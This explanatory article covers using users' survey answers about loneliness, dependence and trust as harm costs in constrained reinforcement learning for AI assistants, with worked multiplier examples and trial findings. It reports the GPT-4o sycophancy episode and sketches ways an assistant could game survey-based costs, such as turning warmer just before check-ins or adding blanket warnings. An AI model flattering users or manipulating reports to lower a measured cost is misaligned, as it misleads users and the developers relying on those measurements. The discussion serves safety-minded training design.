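# Using self-reported wellbeing and trust surveys as cost signals in AI training

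## What it means to treat a survey answer as a cost

Training with survey-based costs means making an AI assistant as useful as possible while keeping estimated harm to its users under a stated limit. The estimate comes from the users' own answers to survey questions. The harms are relational: loneliness, dependence on the assistant, and lost or undeserved trust in it. The limit and the mathematics for enforcing it come from constrained reinforcement learning. The method also draws on survey researchers' long experience with how inaccurate people's answers can be.

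Developers shape an assistant's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model that has learned to predict which of two replies people prefer. A cost is a separate number, assigned for harm done at a step of the interaction.

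### Usefulness under a budget

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. At each step t a system is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t, earns a reward r(s_t, a_t) and passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The rule that picks the actions is the policy, π. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far plus whatever the system stores about the user, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the model itself. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost c(s_t, a_t) and a limit d:

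maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. The limit d is the cost budget, and a policy that exceeds it is ruled out, however much reward it collects.

Suppose an assistant sends each user a weekly check-in, and each user counts as either harmed or not harmed that week. One user's week is one run of the process. A harmed user adds a cost of 1 at the end of the week and an unharmed user adds 0, with no discounting (γ = 1), so J_C is the expected share of users harmed in a week. The developer sets the limit d = 0.05, which allows 5% of users to be harmed. This figure is arbitrary. With a million users, it allows 50,000 people to be harmed each week, and because the limit applies to an average, they may be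 the same people every week. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe limits that must hold at every step, which suit a robot arm with a maximum torque but not this case, because nobody can promise that no user will ever feel lonely.

Searching only among policies that keep to the budget is hard with a large model, so a common method turns the limit into a price. It trains the policy on r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the weight on cost, and after each round it corrects λ:

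λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d))

Here Ĵ_C is the latest estimate of J_C and η is a step size. If λ is 1, η is 2 and the estimate is 8% harmed, λ rises by 2 × (0.08 − 0.05) to 1.06, and the next round of training gives up slightly more usefulness to avoid harm. An estimate of 3% would then lower λ to 1.02. If the estimate stays below the 5% budget for long enough, λ falls to zero and stops there, because a negative λ would reward the model for doing harm. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule after every policy update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the simple update accumulates past error and can oscillate.

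The rule uses only the survey estimate. If the estimate is 4% while the true share is 12%, λ gradually falls to zero and training continues as if the assistant were within its budget. The quality of the answers therefore matters much more here than in a survey used only for a presentation.

### Why not a fixed penalty

A developer could instead choose a fixed weight w and train on r − wc, the reward minus the weighted harm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is the multiplier rule with a step size of zero, and they argue against it when a requirement is non-negotiable.

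They have a small example in which it fails outright. The task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while sin x stays at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. Now drop the limit and minimise cos x + w sin x instead. Any w below 1 gives 90 degrees, where sin x is twice what the limit allows. Any w above 1 gives 0 degrees, which avoids the "harm" completely and does as badly as possible on the task. No weight lands on 30. (The plain multiplier rule has trouble here too: Ramirez and colleagues recover the right answer with a modified update that damps the swings.)

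It is less clear how far this carries over to assistants. Kushwaha and colleagues note that linear programming can solve a small CMDP with known probabilities exactly, if the policy may choose among actions at random, and that the right multiplier exists under suitable conditions. A good fixed weight therefore exists in such cases, but it is hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues replicate a case in which a developer wants to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters, and hitting that target with a fixed penalty takes seven training runs. The weight also has to be reset when the model or its users change, because the effect of a given w depends on the scale of the reward and on how hard the harm is to avoid, and both of these change. A limit such as "at most 5% harmed" keeps the same meaning after these changes.

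A budget also makes developers more accountable, because raising d from 5% to 8% is a visible decision that somebody has to defend. Lowering w has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are fine for soft preferences, so a developer willing to accept more loneliness for more usefulness at a constant rate doesn't need a budget. The case for a budget rests on the view that this trade should stop past some level of harm.

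A budget also changes what training pushes towards. If a survey score is part of the reward, every improvement in the answers earns more reward, whereas under a budget with room to spare, λ is zero and better answers earn nothing. OpenAI ran into trouble with user feedback as a reward in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and endorse whatever they brought to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after launch. A budget would not eliminate this pressure, because when the limit binds, λ stays above zero and training pushes for better survey answers by whatever route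 is easiest.

### Harms that leave little trace in a transcript

Developers need to ask users about loneliness because they can't determine it from chat logs alone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*. A user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable, but over some weeks the answers together keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. Someone judging each turn separately would find nothing wrong.

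The harm in that story arrives late and builds up in small amounts, so it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies to assign the cost to (researchers call this the credit-assignment problem). It also happens mostly outside the chat, and Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem. Some of it is a feeling, such as loneliness, and two people with identical message histories can differ completely in how lonely they are.

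Usage figures are a poor substitute for survey answers. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily or weekly return as a sign that the product is useful, but also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. A user who comes back every morning may be well served, or may have stopped making ordinary decisions alone. The subject of the conversations doesn't show which is true either. In the MIT Media Lab's research with OpenAI, a filter that flagged emotional talk as a sign of dependence would have picked out the wrong chats. Personal conversations went with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence, while non-personal conversations tended to go with more dependence, especially among heavy users.

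Outside raters are a better source of costs than usage counts, and the best-known work on language models relies on them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harm judgements, then fine-tuned a small open model, Alpaca-7B, using the kind of multiplier described above. They describe this as the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They began with a limit on the cost of every reply to every prompt, found that impractical, and limited the average cost instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method doesn't formally guarantee that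 the finished model meets even the average limit, and proposes a limit that holds with high probability. Other successors, listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), also change how training states or enforces the limit.

The method already exists, but it lacks the right labels for relational harm. A crowdworker reads one question and one answer, so the reassuring reply about the romantic signals would pass all 14 categories. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) makes the related point that safe RLHF treats each reply as an isolated decision, and that errors in the learned rewards and costs compound over long sequences.

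Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) study a case closer to a survey in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. They assume that the developer knows the limit but cannot write down the cost, so they learn the cost from an evaluator who labels whole stretches of behaviour safe or unsafe. They argue that binary labels suit people because people give numerical ratings less consistently. But they test their method on simulated robots and cars, where the evaluator can see everything relevant. With loneliness, only the user can see most of the evidence.

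A self-report can cover the user's hours away from the screen, weeks of conversation at once, and feelings that no log contains. But the user's view also has gaps. For example, someone who relies on an assistant for every decision may sincerely describe this as being well organised.

### What a survey answer contains

Write U for a person's underlying state, for instance their actual loneliness on the scale that the survey uses, and Y for the report, the answer they give. A simple model of the relation is

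Y = U + B + E

B is response bias, systematic error from the wording of the question, politeness, or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. E is random error from causes such as a bad night's sleep or a mistaken tap. The developer receives Y only if the person answers. Let A be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't (nonresponse), and let p = Pr(A = 1), the person's response propensity.

In the weekly check-in, a cutoff on the scale separates harmed from not harmed. The budget applies to the share of all users whose U is past the cutoff, but counting the returned surveys gives the share of respondents whose Y is past it. Whether the second share can stand in for the first depends on three questions, and each later step of the method is an attempt to answer one of them.

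Surveying more users doesn't remove bias in their answers. If a million people each understate their loneliness by a point, their average is also a point too low. Random error is a smaller problem because it cancels out of an average over many people, but it can still distort the share of people who score past a cutoff. When few people are harmed, the survey can overstate that share, because there are many more unharmed people who could be misclassified as harmed than harmed people who could be missed.

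If every user has the same probability p of answering, missing answers only make the estimate less precise. If lonely or disenchanted users answer less often than contented ones, the survey undercounts them, and collecting more surveys doesn't correct this.

An ordinary survey researcher can usually treat B and p as facts about the respondents, but here both may depend on the assistant's policy, π. An assistant that grows warmer just before the check-in might influence the reports, lowering reported loneliness without changing actual loneliness. Because λ responds to the report, training would reward this. Almost no other use of surveys has this problem, because here the assistant being studied is also being trained to improve the survey result.

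### Proposals and practice

The closest published proposal is from Anderson and colleagues, who argue in a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of approval at the next turn. They rank the possible training signals by expense. The least expensive are markers that a rater can score on a single turn, such as whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty. Models that predict outcomes from a partial conversation come next. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by outcomes such as less regret, which requires collecting those outcomes later. They say these signals belong in "multi-objective, constrained post-training", where post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

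Unlike the weekly check-in, the proposal from Anderson and colleagues sets explicit limits on kinds of behaviour, namely unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate, and manipulation, and treats longer-term outcomes mainly as something to aim for. Counting reported harm as a cost against a budget goes a short step further. They would use opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.

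They answer the objection that such follow-ups will be biased, sparse and a threat to privacy by arguing that the alternative is to optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a persuasive defence of collecting the data, but it doesn't show that the data are good enough to use for adjusting a multiplier, and making the survey opt-in makes it harder to account for who answers.

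No AI developer appears to have published a training run in which users' survey answers act as a constraint. Public statements suggest that developers use feedback as a reward instead. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to revise its use of feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but did not mention surveys or limits. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, a customer story from Slingshot AI's computing supplier, Nebius, reports that Slingshot finishes training its mental-health assistant, Ash, with reinforcement learning on conversation outcomes and user behaviour. The story is thin evidence, and it describes neither survey answers nor a budget.

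A developer can feasibly survey people repeatedly. CloudResearch's *How OpenAI Ran a Month-Long Study with a Thousand Participants* reports that the 2025 trial OpenAI ran with MIT had 981 participants, each with 28 daily contacts, four weekly surveys and two longer assessments, and that retention was above 80%. These are the vendor's own figures, and the participants had been recruited for a study and had agreed to be surveyed.

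## Deciding what the cost should measure: wellbeing, trust or dependence

The weekly check-in counts each user as harmed or unharmed, so the developer has to define "harmed". It could mean being in a low mood, disliking conversations with the assistant, feeling lonely, struggling to do without the assistant, or no longer trusting it. One of these harms can decrease while another increases in the same person. For example, a charming assistant may improve a user's mood and deepen their dependence in the same week, so whether the multiplier rises or falls depends on which harm the developer measures.

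### Mood, satisfaction and the general scales

Momentary mood responds fastest to what an assistant does, and a developer can measure it with one tap at the end of a chat. It can serve as a proxy for the upset a conversation causes, but it is a poor guide to how someone's life is going. Anderson and colleagues mention the athlete whose training hurts but who is proud of it, and the smoker who enjoys smoking but dislikes the habit. An assistant that points out the flaw in a user's business plan will probably put the user in a worse mood, and a cost on low mood would penalize the assistant for that. The easiest way for the assistant to avoid the penalty would be to praise the plan instead.

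Satisfaction ratings measure how users judge the assistant in a conversation, so they can reveal rude, confusing or useless replies. They are a poor guide to harm that develops more slowly. The user who kept asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals would probably have given most of the replies the highest rating.

For anything longer-lasting, researchers mostly use short standard questionnaires.

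| Instrument | What it measures | A typical item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | General wellbeing over two weeks | How often the person has felt cheerful and in good spirits |
| PHQ-GAD-4 | Symptoms of depression and anxiety over two weeks | How often the person has felt nervous, anxious or on edge |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Judgement of life as a whole | Whether the person's life is close to their ideal |
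| UCLA loneliness scale (8-item form) | Loneliness | How often the person lacks companionship |
| Lubben-6 | Social connectedness | How many friends the person hears from at least once a month |
| Trust-in-automation scales | Trust in a machine or program | Whether the system is dependable |

The general wellbeing scales cover what matters most, but an assistant has little influence on the scores. Losing a job usually affects a WHO-5 score more than any chatbot does. Private events like this roughly average out over many users, but some events affect everybody at once. If the share of users below the cutoff rises from 5% to 7% every winter, λ rises too, and training changes the assistant in response to the season. A developer therefore needs a comparison group, such as users who still have the previous version.

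Another problem with life satisfaction is that people get used to changes, so a short-term gain may not last. Anderson and colleagues still recommend the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a measure of flourishing, for evaluating whole studies, which is a more modest use than adjusting a multiplier every week.

Loneliness is closer to what people fear from AI companions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. The preprint also reports no significant overall effect on loneliness compared with a control group. A developer using loneliness as a cost signal would have found nothing to correct.

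The answer depends on what the chatbot is compared with, though. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which texting a random human peer every day reduced loneliness and worked better than a highly supportive chatbot. A chatbot that seems harmless compared with no contact may still leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have texted a person.

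### Dependence as a separate quantity

The 2025 trial that OpenAI ran with MIT measured loneliness and dependence separately. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Over four weeks, they collected more than 300,000 messages and tracked loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They measured dependence with the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale and problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

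The voice versions at first seemed to help with loneliness, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Heavier daily use was also associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less socialising. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate use, less dependence. A limit on loneliness would therefore push an assistant away from such conversations, while a limit on dependence would push it towards them. If a developer averaged the two measures into one "relational harm" score, these opposing effects would partly cancel out.

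Dependence also needs a narrower definition than its everyday meaning. People rely on maps and calculators without harm, and someone who acts on an assistant's advice every week may simply be getting good advice. Emotional dependence is easier to regard as a harm, but missing something when it's gone is an ordinary part of liking it.

### An assistant made warmer and colder on purpose

The most informative test of these candidate measures is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Across two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total, the researchers varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with users and recorded nearly all of these measures.

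The researchers altered Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more humorous and more invested in the user, and led it to simulate emotions and claim lived experience. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Steering also kept the persona more stable than a written prompt did. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

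In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

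After every conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm versions (strengths above 0) scored 11 points higher on engagement than the cold ones (below 0). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed over the month. Ratings from a single session, which RLHF usually relies on, therefore overstate how much people will prefer a warm assistant some weeks later.

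By contrast, attachment averaged 6 points higher over the month with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues measured it as "separation distress", asking participants at the end of each week how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings also rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so it reflects the end of the study as much as growing attachment. The 6-point difference is sounder evidence of attachment because both groups faced the same ending.

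Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades and attachment grows in healthy human relationships too. They are worried because participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week at the same time.

The warm versions had no measurable effect on wellbeing. Participants completed the WHO-5, PHQ-GAD-4, UCLA and Lubben scales before and after the four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

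Even with an interval this narrow, a large product could harm many users. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff marks the worst 5% of users. If everyone's emotional health dropped by 0.05 standard deviations, which is the edge of the interval, the share past the cutoff would rise to about 5.5%. With a million users, that is roughly 5,000 more people.

The topic of conversation had a clearer effect on emotional health than the model's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters ended 0.06 standard deviations below people who discussed policy. But compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed level. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, but caution that they did not assign people to the two trials at random. A cost based on the difference between the personal and policy groups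 could therefore count a lack of improvement as harm.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high after a month as after one session, which suggests that people were not just being polite, though again the groups compared were not randomly assigned.

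The check supports the survey item as a measure of differences between people. It gives less support to the difference between models, because the warm versions did not differ significantly from the cold ones in average goodbyes. The moderately warm model drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest also drew unexpectedly many.

### Which costs would have caught the warm model

A developer could have used each of these quantities in turn as the cost signal and checked whether the warm versions of the model had a higher cost than the cold ones. The differences below are either averaged over the month or measured at its end.

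| Candidate cost | Warm versions compared with cold | Result for the warm versions |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement rating | 7.4 points more engaging | Passes, with a lower cost |
| Poor mood after a conversation | 2.5 points better mood | Passes, with a lower cost |
| Low helpfulness rating | No clear difference | Passes |
| Poor emotional health | No difference found | Passes |
| Poor social health, including loneliness | No significant difference | Passes |
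| Saying goodbye | No significant difference | Passes |
| Reliance on the model | 2.7 points higher | Flagged, weakly |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher | Flagged |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Flagged |

The warmer versions scored worse only on the questions about attachment and reliance, and a developer who penalised low mood or low satisfaction would have pushed the assistant to be warmer. This doesn't prove that separation distress is the right cost signal. Someone who believes that harm means worse health could conclude from the same table that the warm model did no harm in four weeks.

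The reliance result is also hard to interpret because its two questions measure different things. One asks whether the person used the model's information or acted on its advice that week, which a developer would hope for from a useful assistant. The other, about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, is closer to dependence.

A budget also needs a definition of a harmed user, because a difference between averages doesn't show whether the budget was exceeded. Kirk and colleagues offer one possible definition. They classified participants by whether their liking for the model and their separation distress rose or fell over the month, and found that liking fell while distress rose in 23.0% of them. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version of the model instead of a cold one, one more person would fit this pattern.

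One in 23 is 4.3 percentage points, and together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28 it implies that roughly 21% of people with a cold version and 25% with a warm one fitted the pattern. Against the 5% budget of the weekly check-in, every version fails. The pattern is too broad for such a budget, since it includes anyone whose distress rose at all while their liking fell at all. A limit relative to a reference policy works better:

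J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_ref) + ε

Here π_ref is the policy the developer compares against, and ε is the extra harm the developer will accept. If the cold model is the reference and ε is 2 points, the warm model exceeds the limit by 2.3 points. If ε is 5 points, it passes.

Attachment peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where the model's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. Training could therefore reduce separation distress by making a moderately warm assistant either colder or so effusive that people dislike it. The reward would probably prevent the second, since people also liked the most effusive version less, but a developer who looked only at the falling cost could not tell which had happened. The median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28 on the same scale, not far below the peak.

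### Why trust has no fixed sign

Mood and loneliness scales each have one bad end, but trust can be too low or too high. Suppose a user's trust falls from 80 to 65 out of 100 over a month. If the assistant answers 90% of that user's questions correctly, the user now trusts it too little, perhaps because of one memorable mistake, and will ignore good answers. If it answers 65% correctly, the user's trust now matches its accuracy. A rise from 65 to 80 is just as ambiguous. A cost on falling trust would penalize an assistant for admitting that it is unsure, and a cost on rising trust would penalize it for improving.

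Trust can also rise while the system stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another group's had a profile of the user drawn from a survey, and the control group's had no personal information. In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by about 0.14 points a session, and feelings of closeness rose by about 0.15.

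The control group's chatbot retained nothing between days, so it was the same system on the fifth day as on the first, yet people rated it higher by the end. Either they underrated it at the start or they overrated it by the end, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

### Charging for the gap between trust and reliability

John Lee and Katrina See gave the standard account of this problem in a 2004 review of trust in automation. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads people to rely on a system where it fails, and distrust leads them to neglect it where it works. They use "resolution" to mean how closely a person's trust follows differences in the system's ability.

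This suggests charging for the distance between trust and reliability, whichever is higher:

G = Σ w_k |T_k − R_k|

Here k indexes kinds of task, w_k is the share of a user's requests of kind k, T_k is how often the user expects a right answer to those requests, and R_k is how often the assistant gives one.

A user might ask about recipes half the time and medication the other half, and expect 80% of the answers on each topic to be right. The assistant answers 95% of the recipe questions and 65% of the medication questions correctly. Average trust and average reliability are both 80%, so one general question about trust would show no gap. But the user underestimates the assistant by 15 points on recipes and overestimates it by 15 points on medication, so G is 15. If only overtrust counts, max(0, T_k − R_k) replaces the absolute difference and G falls to 7.5, all of it from medication.

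The formula needs trust and accuracy in the same units. Trust-in-automation scales record agreement with statements such as "the system is dependable", and an accuracy of 65% can't be subtracted from a rating of 6 out of 7. The developer therefore has to ask users how often they expect the assistant to be right on each kind of task, then grade a sample of real answers of each kind. That is feasible for medication or programming, where graders can establish the right answer. Relationship advice usually has no answer key, so the gap is hardest to compute in the conversations where relational harm is most likely.

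A developer can instead observe which suggestions people accept. After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a task about alternative uses for a household object, and the chatbot made some impossible suggestions. Participants believed part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so accepting an impossible suggestion was a sign of overtrust.

Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions than the control group. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted more plausible ones, by 0.48 on average, but this came from an exploratory analysis without correction for multiple tests, and accepting good suggestions is not a harm. The task separates well-placed reliance from misplaced reliance, which a trust rating cannot do. It is unclear whether people's behaviour with a household object predicts their behaviour with a prescription.

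Penalizing the gap between expected and actual accuracy also has loopholes. If people expect 60% of answers to be right and the assistant achieves 90%, it could shrink the gap by becoming less accurate. The reward for usefulness discourages this, and penalizing only overtrust removes the incentive. But an assistant can then lower the cost by attaching warnings to everything until people distrust its good answers too. A developer who penalizes only overtrust therefore needs a second budget for distrust, or at least needs to measure it regularly.

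### Writing down the definition

A developer can resolve most of these difficulties before training by writing down which harm the cost should measure, which direction of change counts as harm, over what period, and who decides whether the harm has occurred.

The survey should describe the harm specifically enough for a user to deny it. "Dependence" is too vague, but a user can deny that they find it hard to make ordinary decisions without the assistant. The developer can then check whether a higher score indicates harm by asking whether a very good assistant would produce the same answers. People would certainly act on a very good assistant's advice more often, so acting on advice should count as a cost only alongside another answer, such as having stopped turning to other people. In the Google DeepMind study, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends,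 acquaintances and experts for advice, which is more worrying than greater use of the chatbot alone.

The cost should be measured over a period long enough for the harm to appear. A one-session measure would have missed most of what Kirk and colleagues found, and even four weeks may be too short for effects on health. But a cost that takes three months to appear can't correct next week's training, which tempts developers to choose something they can measure sooner and call it the same thing. A developer who uses separation distress as a proxy for later harm to someone's social life should say so and eventually check whether it predicts that harm.

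Deciding whose judgement counts is the hardest part, because critics argue that a developer who picks a wellbeing measure is being paternalistic by imposing a contested idea of a good life. The objection has some force. In the Kirk trial, 45.2% of participants came to like the model more and also became sadder to stop using it, and they may simply have enjoyed it. A limit on separation distress would work against these users' preferences. Since one policy serves everyone, they would get a less warm assistant because of how other people had responded.

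Anderson and colleagues answer the objection by giving users a choice. Users of their opt-in mode would see brief reasons when the assistant pushes back, and could overrule it or leave. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. But leaving wellbeing out of training also makes a choice on users' behalf, and a budget is less intrusive than maximising a wellbeing score because it takes effect only when its limit is exceeded.

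Opting in works less well for dependence, because the people most attached to a warm assistant may be the least likely to choose a cooler one. The assistant also partly shapes their preference, since using the warm versions for a month made people want more AI companionship. This is a reason not to treat current preferences as final, but a developer could use the same argument to override almost anyone's preferences.

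The charge of paternalism is weakest when users themselves say that something is wrong. A developer could ask users who score high on dependence whether they want to rely on the assistant less, and count only those who say yes. If 100 users pass the cutoff and 60 want to cut back, only those 60 count toward the cost. The developer lets the other 40 judge their own lives, and accepts that some of them may be too dependent to see the problem.

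## Writing the questions and turning answers into numbers

If the weekly check-in asks about loneliness, small choices of wording and layout change the answers. These effects are part of the response bias B in the model Y = U + B + E. How much they matter depends partly on the kind of limit. With an absolute limit of 5%, the reported share of harmed users must be accurate. With a limit relative to a reference policy, a bias that affects both policies equally mostly cancels out, but it can still hide a difference. If half of all harmed users don't report the harm, a true gap of 3 percentage points appears as 1.5, and an assistant that should have failed a 2-point margin passes.

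### Embarrassment, agreement and question order

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Few people like to admit that they are lonely or rely on a chatbot, so their answers will probably understate relational harm. Keeping answers confidential and not using a human interviewer both help. Researchers also sometimes ask respondents about other people instead of themselves.

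People who run online platforms are familiar with the effect of that last change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 participants, mostly from companies that rank posts and videos. Several participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also got different answers. The paper gives no figures for these differences, so they are practitioners' experience rather than a measured effect.

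An impersonal question is less embarrassing to answer, but it measures the user's opinion of other people. A user who says that people get too attached to assistants may not be attached at all. A developer can use the impersonal version to check answers to the personal one, but shouldn't use it as a cost signal. Behaviour is a better check where it has been recorded, such as whether users took the optional goodbye in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

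Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Jon Krosnick's 1999 review of survey research put its average size at about 10%. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The separation-distress item in the Kirk trial was a statement to agree with, so it is open to this bias. The bias did little to distort the comparison between the warm and cold groups, because people in both were presumably equally prone to it. It would be a bigger problem for an absolute budget. If 4% of users are truly dependent and a tenth of the rest agree with any statement, the measured rate is 13.6%, and λ keeps rising in response to harm that mostly doesn't exist.

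A developer can avoid most of the bias from people who habitually agree with statements by asking "how often" or "how much" instead of asking for agreement. Pairing each statement with its opposite also works, because someone who agrees with both scores near the middle. But pairing makes the survey longer, and people sometimes miss the word "not".

Earlier questions affect the answers to later ones by bringing a subject to mind. *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't*, a paper on weather and reported wellbeing, cites several examples, including a 2012 analysis of Gallup polls by the economist Angus Deaton. In that analysis, people who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives lower, by almost as much as unemployment lowers such ratings. A product team that adds a question about the news above the loneliness question could therefore raise reported loneliness even if users are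 no lonelier. The cost question should come first, and the order should stay the same for every policy and every week. If the order has to change, the developer can run both versions on random halves of the users for a while and measure the difference in answers.

### Scales where everyone answers 4 or 5

Participants in the 2024 workshop also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Most posts are good enough to count as "worth your time", for example. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". These options separate good videos from excellent ones, which is useful to a company that wants to recommend the excellent ones.

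A survey used as a cost signal for harm should have most of its answer options at the bad end. If "not good" is the only option that signals harm, a mildly disappointed user and a badly hurt one will give the same answer. A question about how often somebody felt they had no one to turn to could offer "never", "once or twice", "on most days", "every day" and "nearly all the time".

Questions with more answer options take more effort to answer. *Simple Surveys* (Sengupta, Srebro and Evans, 2019) compared yes/no questions, five-point scales, sliders and pairwise comparisons by having people judge street scenes, paintings and animal clips. Sliders predicted an individual's other judgements best but took 40% to 80% longer. Yes/no questions were quick and predicted the group's overall judgements best. The multiplier needs only a figure for the whole group, so a yes/no question may be enough. However,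 only about 50 people tested each format, and judging a painting is easier than judging one's own loneliness.

### Current mood and the weather

When people judge their whole lives, they may use their present mood as a shortcut. In a famous telephone study that Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983, people reported lower life satisfaction on rainy days than on sunny ones. Other early experiments found that people reported higher wellbeing after finding a coin on a photocopier or receiving a free chocolate bar. If these effects were typical, a monthly loneliness score would mostly measure people's mood in the half hour before they answered.

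The original results don't appear to be typical. Later studies with large samples from the United States and Canada found no weather effect of the original size, though one found that rain lowered wellbeing somewhat. Psychologists also repeated mood experiments nine times, with 118 to 401 people each time. Most attempts found no significant effect on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

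Defenders of the original study argued that people in one replication had answered many other questions first, so their mood might have affected those answers instead. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, replied that the original participants had also spent hours in the rain or sun before the phone call, and had presumably judged plenty of other things in that time. The replications are the better guide, and they indicate that ordinary mood is a minor problem for a survey of thousands of people. But a mood that the assistant itself creates just before the question doesn't average out.

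### People who use the same scale differently

Two equally lonely people may answer 60 and 75 out of 100 because one of them avoids high numbers. Some people use only 0, 5 and 10 on an eleven-point scale. These habits are hard to separate from real differences because nobody can observe the underlying state.

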